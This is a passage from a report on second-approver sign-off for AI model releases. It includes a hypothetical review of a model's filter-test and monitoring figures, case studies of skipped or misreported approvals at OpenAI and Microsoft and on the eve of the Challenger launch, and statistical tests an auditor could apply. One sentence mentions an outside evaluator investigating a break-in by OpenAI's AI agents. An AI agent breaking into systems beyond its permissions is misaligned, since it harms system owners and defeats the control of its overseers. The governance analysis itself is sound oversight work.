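Buyers could improve their reviews cheaply through their contracts. For example, a hospital could require its supplier to give 30 days' notice of any change to a model or its filters, and to report serious incidents at other hospitals. The hospital would reconsider its own acceptance of the risks after each notice or report.

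### A quarterly review of Larkspur 2

Suppose senior managers review Larkspur 2 on 14 April 2027, three months after its release to selected customers. Ruth Pellow, the chief executive, and Imran Dass, the second approver, attend with the heads of product, security and safeguards. A non-executive director chairs so that Pellow and Dass don't run a review of their own decision. The head of internal audit presents findings but has no say in the decisions.

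Everyone receives the figures a week earlier. The meeting lasts two hours.

| Item | Figures | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Outside testing finished on 12 March, two days early. The better filters, due today, are two weeks late. | Add no customers until the filters are ready. Pellow and Dass decide by 16 April whether to accept the new date. |
| Exposure | 438 of the permitted 500 organisations have access. Three want web access. | Refuse web access under this record. The head of product may request a separate acceptance. |
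| Filters | Weekly tests: 13 successes in 1,200 attempts. On 2 March, outside testers found a method that worked 6 times in 100. Engineers blocked it the next day, and both approvers renewed the acceptance on 8 March after 500 more attempts. | No further action, since the approvers reopened and renewed the acceptance correctly. |
| Accounts | Nine people obtained more than one account. One had four. | Reopen the acceptance today. |
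| Monitoring | Automated monitors check 94% of conversations. The rest belong to a hospital group that keeps its own logs. The slowest detection of a problem took 38 days. | The head of security arranges for the group to run the monitors itself by 31 May, or its access ends. |
| Benefits | Trial customers save 7,600 staff hours a month, not the expected 9,000. | Use the lower figure at renewal. |
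| Other acceptances | The company has 20 in force. Two have passed their expiry dates. | Suspend both uses until the approvers for each have signed again. |
| Renewal | The Larkspur record expires on 14 July. | Staff deliver a new evidence package by 14 June. |

The fourth item is the most serious because duplicate accounts are one of the failure conditions in the record. Customer support had treated the extra accounts as a billing problem and closed them without telling either approver.

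Someone with four accounts could make 20 attempts, five on each. At the original success rate of 0.9%, the chance of getting at least one dangerous answer would be 1 − 0.991²⁰, or about 17%, compared with the 5% in the record. With the record's other assumptions unchanged, the residual risk would be:

1 × 0.17 × 0.002 = 0.00034, or about 1 in 3,000

That is more than three times the risk that Pellow and Dass accepted. It is also higher than the 1 in 5,000 risk at which Pellow was originally willing to approve a public release, so neither approver can dismiss it as minor.

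The head of security has until 20 April to link each account to one verified person, and customer support must report any further duplicates the same day. The managers can't renew the acceptance by a vote, however senior they are. Pellow and Dass must each record a new view and sign again by 21 April, or the company withdraws access from all 438 organisations. Under the minutes, staff at the hospitals get a week's warning that this could happen, so they can prepare to work without the model.

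## How approvals fail and how an auditor can tell

The managers who reviewed Larkspur 2 had honest records. In a less careful company, someone might release a model without asking the approvers, or falsely tell colleagues that the approvers had agreed. The second approver might give way under pressure, or sign before the tests finish. Staff might also treat a genuine approval as covering something the approvers never considered. The file can still look complete after any of these failures.

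### Approval skipped: GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most capable models. In a statement for the AI safety summit in Britain, OpenAI (2023) said the board approved decisions by either company to deploy a model above a certain capability threshold. It did not review earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes the same arrangement, and Microsoft dates its procedures to 2021, well before any law required them.

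This was a strong rule on paper, because a company could launch a model only with the agreement of a body it did not control alone. But the two companies were not very independent. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and planned to use its technology in many products, as Fortune (2023) reported, so both stood to gain from a launch.

Both companies named GPT-4 as a model the safety board had reviewed. But in 2022, before that review, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation published by The New Yorker in April 2026, which found that the users did not know what they were testing. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

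In 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That statement could be true of 2020 but omit what happened two years later. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 but later confirmed it.

OpenAI probably could not have stopped the test even if it had tried harder, because a veto is much weaker when the other party already has the model on its own servers. OpenAI said in a 2023 statement that it shared the weights of its most powerful models with only one outside company, Microsoft.

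The test seems to have done little harm. According to AIChief, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI policy researcher, testified in 2026 that the model posed no significant risk, but that companies should set strong precedents while the stakes are low. Campbell's point is a good one, since people who skip a review because a model seems harmless are judging its risk without the review meant to assess it.

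### Approval misreported: GPT-4's new features and GPT-4 Turbo

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within days, after staff threatened to leave. Two of the disputes behind the dismissal were about what the safety board had approved.

The earlier dispute is about enhancements to GPT-4. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about the test in India. Toner has since publicly accused him of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024).

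The later dispute is about whether a model needed approval at all. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman said OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". A court heard her sworn video testimony in May 2026, during a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

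Others recall Altman saying that the safety board had approved all three enhancements and that the lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo needed no review. Toner and Murati each contradict one of these claims. Musk's lawyers used both women's testimony to attack Altman's credibility when he testified, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI argued the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company.

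The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the approvals. Murati's testimony deserves more weight than second-hand reporting because she gave it under oath. But it is one person's memory of a conversation, and she was not a neutral witness, since she also testified that Altman had undermined her. Her testimony also concerns what Altman told her, not whether the safety board eventually reviewed GPT-4 Turbo.

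Better records could have settled both disputes quickly. If the safety board had sent the directors a signed decision on each enhancement, nobody would have had to rely on Altman's word. An honest executive can also misreport an approval, for example by remembering that a meeting discussed three features but forgetting that it approved only one. Legal advice that a model needs no review should be written down too, and sent to the reviewers so they can object. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board would have the same problem if it learned of approvals only from the chief executive.

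### Pressed into agreeing: the eve of the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters had failed. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, sealed these joints with pairs of rubber O-rings, and the secondary ring was supposed to hold if hot gas got past the primary one. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident reconstructed the events of the previous night from the testimony of the people involved.

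On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the launch temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C). They feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. Roger Boisjoly, one of them, compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. On the coldest previous launch, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), more soot had got past a primary ring than on any other launch.

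At 8:45 that evening, Thiokol held a teleconference with staff from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, the vice president who normally signed the flight paperwork, said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

NASA's managers objected. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch if the contractor was against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful launches without it, and that the rule might delay the shuttle until April. The evidence was mixed. Soot had also got past a ring during a launch at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted he couldn't quantify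 the danger.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with colleagues, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw they were making no progress. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

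Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then agreed to recommend the launch. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read their reasons to NASA, saying that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far and that the secondary ring would seal the joint if the primary failed. Hardy asked for a written version, which Kilminster signed and faxed.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign. Mulloy later testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature and that asking for it would have been unusual. McDonald kept arguing for a delay after the call. NASA's managers told him the decision was not his concern and they would pass on his views in an advisory capacity.

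Around midnight, Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the head of the shuttle programme. They told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but did not mention the argument about the O-rings. Mulloy thought that his own level was responsible for that issue and had already resolved it. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director all approved the flight without knowing that Thiokol had first advised against it. The launch director told the Commission that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

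People disagreed afterwards about how much pressure there had been. Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, and he and Lund remembered a calm discussion that ended in a judgement call. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. But Lund also said that Thiokol normally had to prove its boosters were ready, and that on this night its managers had tried to prove the boosters would fail and could not. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. That seems right, because in the half-hour Thiokol reinterpreted old tests but had no new result about the cold.

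Hardy refused to overrule the contractor, so Thiokol effectively had a veto, which is probably why so much of the argument was aimed at changing the company's position. Within Thiokol, Lund was the engineering check on Kilminster's commercial programme. When Lund agreed to think like a manager, both men still had to agree, but both were now judging as managers. An AI developer could guard against this by requiring new evidence, not just an explanation or an appeal to think about the customer, before a second approver withdraws a refusal.

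### Approval given before the evidence is complete

Kilminster had already certified the boosters once, on 9 January, 18 days before anyone at Thiokol heard about the cold. Certifying early was normal, and NASA had a management team to handle problems that arose before launch. But neither that certificate nor the other readiness paperwork mentioned O-ring damage on earlier flights. A senior manager reading the file on 27 January would have had no reason to connect the weather with the O-rings.

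AI developers face the same temptation when a launch date is fixed. Suppose the last test of a model's filters ends on Monday and the launch is on Tuesday. The approvers might sign on the Friday before, "subject to satisfactory results". By Monday the company has told customers and booked the advertising, so the approvers will be more inclined to accept a disappointing result than they would have been a week earlier.

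Approvers can reasonably sign early if they have already decided what result would pass and the approval takes effect only once both have seen the figures. They aren't ready to sign if they can't say what result would be good enough.

### Scope drift

From December 1982, NASA classed the booster joint as a part with no backup whose failure could kill the crew. In July 1985, after an inspection showed that a primary ring had failed on an earlier flight, NASA imposed a launch constraint, which required someone to resolve or waive the problem before each flight. Mulloy waived it six times in a row before Challenger. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

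The Presidential Commission found that NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it, then treated it as an acceptable risk. Each safe return made the next waiver easier to justify. As with the Nimrod, people took a long record of flying as proof of safety, even though some of those flights had damaged the seals.

Drift is hard to notice because each step is small. If ten changes to an AI system each raise its risk by 15%, the total risk is about four times what the approvers accepted (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.05). The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo may also have been partly about scope, since someone could sincerely believe that the review of GPT-4 covered the newer version.

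Two people should approve every waiver, and a second waiver of the same condition should also go to someone more senior. Under that rule, Aldrich would have heard about the O-rings five flights before Challenger.

### Silence and retaliation

After Kilminster read out the new recommendation, Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke up. Hardy later told the Commission that people had been free to speak, and as far as he could tell this was true. But Boisjoly had already argued until he saw no point in continuing, and he believed that managers had the right to decide. McDonald still objected and said so after the call ended.

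Asking a group for objections after its managers have announced a decision is therefore a poor way to find them. It works better to ask each engineer by name, before the decision, for a written recommendation with reasons, and to send these directly to the approvers. On the morning of the launch, the director of the Marshall center heard only that some people at Thiokol had been concerned and that everyone now agreed.

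People may also stay silent because they fear for their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it never fires anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Korbak had been the main technical contact with METR, the outside evaluator investigating a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI had blamed the way he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. Balesni denied leaking the company's secrets. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three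 feared their firing had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect confidential information and keep personnel matters private. But its remaining staff can't see the evidence either, and some may conclude that dissent is dangerous even if the dismissals were fair. A company could reduce this problem by having an independent director examine the evidence before it dismisses anyone who has recently recorded a safety objection, and by giving the employee written reasons. This would also protect the company against false accusations of retaliation.

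### An auditor's tests

Suppose an auditor examines a company's last 40 decisions that needed a second approval and finds warning signs. None of these signs proves that an approval was worthless, because each can have an innocent explanation.

| What to check | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time between evidence and signature | The approver signs ten minutes after receiving 200 pages, or before the last test ends | The approver had followed the testing for weeks |
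| Conditions imposed | None in 40 decisions, or the same wording every time | Teams did the extra work before asking for approval |
| Refusals | None | Teams fixed or withdrew weak proposals earlier |
| Recorded dissent | None on file, but staff privately describe objections | The objectors changed their minds after seeing new results |
| Bypasses | A system is in use without an earlier approval | Its tier did not require a second approval |
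| The signer's understanding | The signer can't describe the main threat or the weakest evidence | The decision is several years old |

The auditor should check how long each decision took, not just the average. If an approver spent four days on each of 39 decisions and ten minutes on one other, the average would still be nearly four days, and the rushed decision may well be the release that mattered most. The company's document system can usually show when the approver first opened the test results. The auditor should also pick several conditions attached to approvals and ask for proof that someone met them.

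To find bypasses, the auditor has to begin with the systems in use and look for an approval that predates each one. Server logs from India, or the complaints users there were already making in November 2022, would have led an auditor to ask what Microsoft was running and who had approved it. An auditor who began with the Deployment Safety Board's files would have found a review of GPT-4 and might have seen nothing wrong. The auditor should also count waivers and emergency approvals, since a company can use exceptions every week without breaking its rules.

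The auditor should interview the two approvers separately about a recent decision, without letting them use notes. Twenty minutes is enough to ask who might cause harm, how they would do it, what the tests could have missed and what would have led the approver to refuse. If both approvers give the same answers in the same phrases, they may have learned the case from one briefing, and their errors are probably correlated.

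An auditor can also check what happened to people who dissented. Suppose eight employees recorded objections and three of them left within a year, compared with 10% of their colleagues. If dissenters were no more likely to leave than anyone else, three or more of the eight would leave only about 4% of the time. This doesn't prove retaliation, since unhappy employees may both object more and leave more, but the auditor should ask those three why they left.

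### Forty decisions and no refusals

A second approver who has never refused anything looks like a rubber stamp. How strong that evidence is depends on the number of decisions. If the approver refuses each proposal with probability q, and the decisions are independent, then:

P(no refusals in n decisions) = (1 − q)ⁿ

| True refusal rate | Chance of no refusals in 40 decisions |
|---|---|
| 2% | 45% |
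| 5% | 13% |
| 7.2% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.5% |

An auditor who finds no refusals in 40 decisions can say with 95% confidence only that the approver's true refusal rate is below about 7%, because 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072. An approver who refused one proposal in ten on average would produce such a record about 1.5% of the time. So the auditor can be fairly sure that this approver refuses fewer than one proposal in ten, but can't distinguish an approver who refuses one in twenty from one who never refuses.

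The most dangerous releases are also the rarest. If a company has made only five tier 3 decisions and approved all five, that record is consistent with a true refusal rate of up to 45%, so an auditor can learn almost nothing from it. The evidence is even weaker when the decisions are related, because five approvals of nearly identical models are closer to one decision than to five.

A low refusal rate may also mean the process works. Suppose product teams began 46 proposals, and the second approver's staff asked hard questions about the drafts. In response, the teams withdrew 6 proposals and strengthened the safeguards in 9 others. The approver then signed the remaining 40. The refusal rate is zero, but the approver's review changed the outcome of 15 of the 46 proposals, about a third. The auditor can check this by comparing early drafts with final versions and asking the teams why they withdrew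 proposals.

Practice cases with planted flaws are a better test of approvers than the number of releases they refuse. The company should not set a target for refusals, because an approver could meet it by rejecting a few harmless email features. If an approver catches nine out of ten serious flaws in practice but has never refused a real release, the proposals have probably been good. An approver who catches two out of ten would probably miss the same flaws in a real release.
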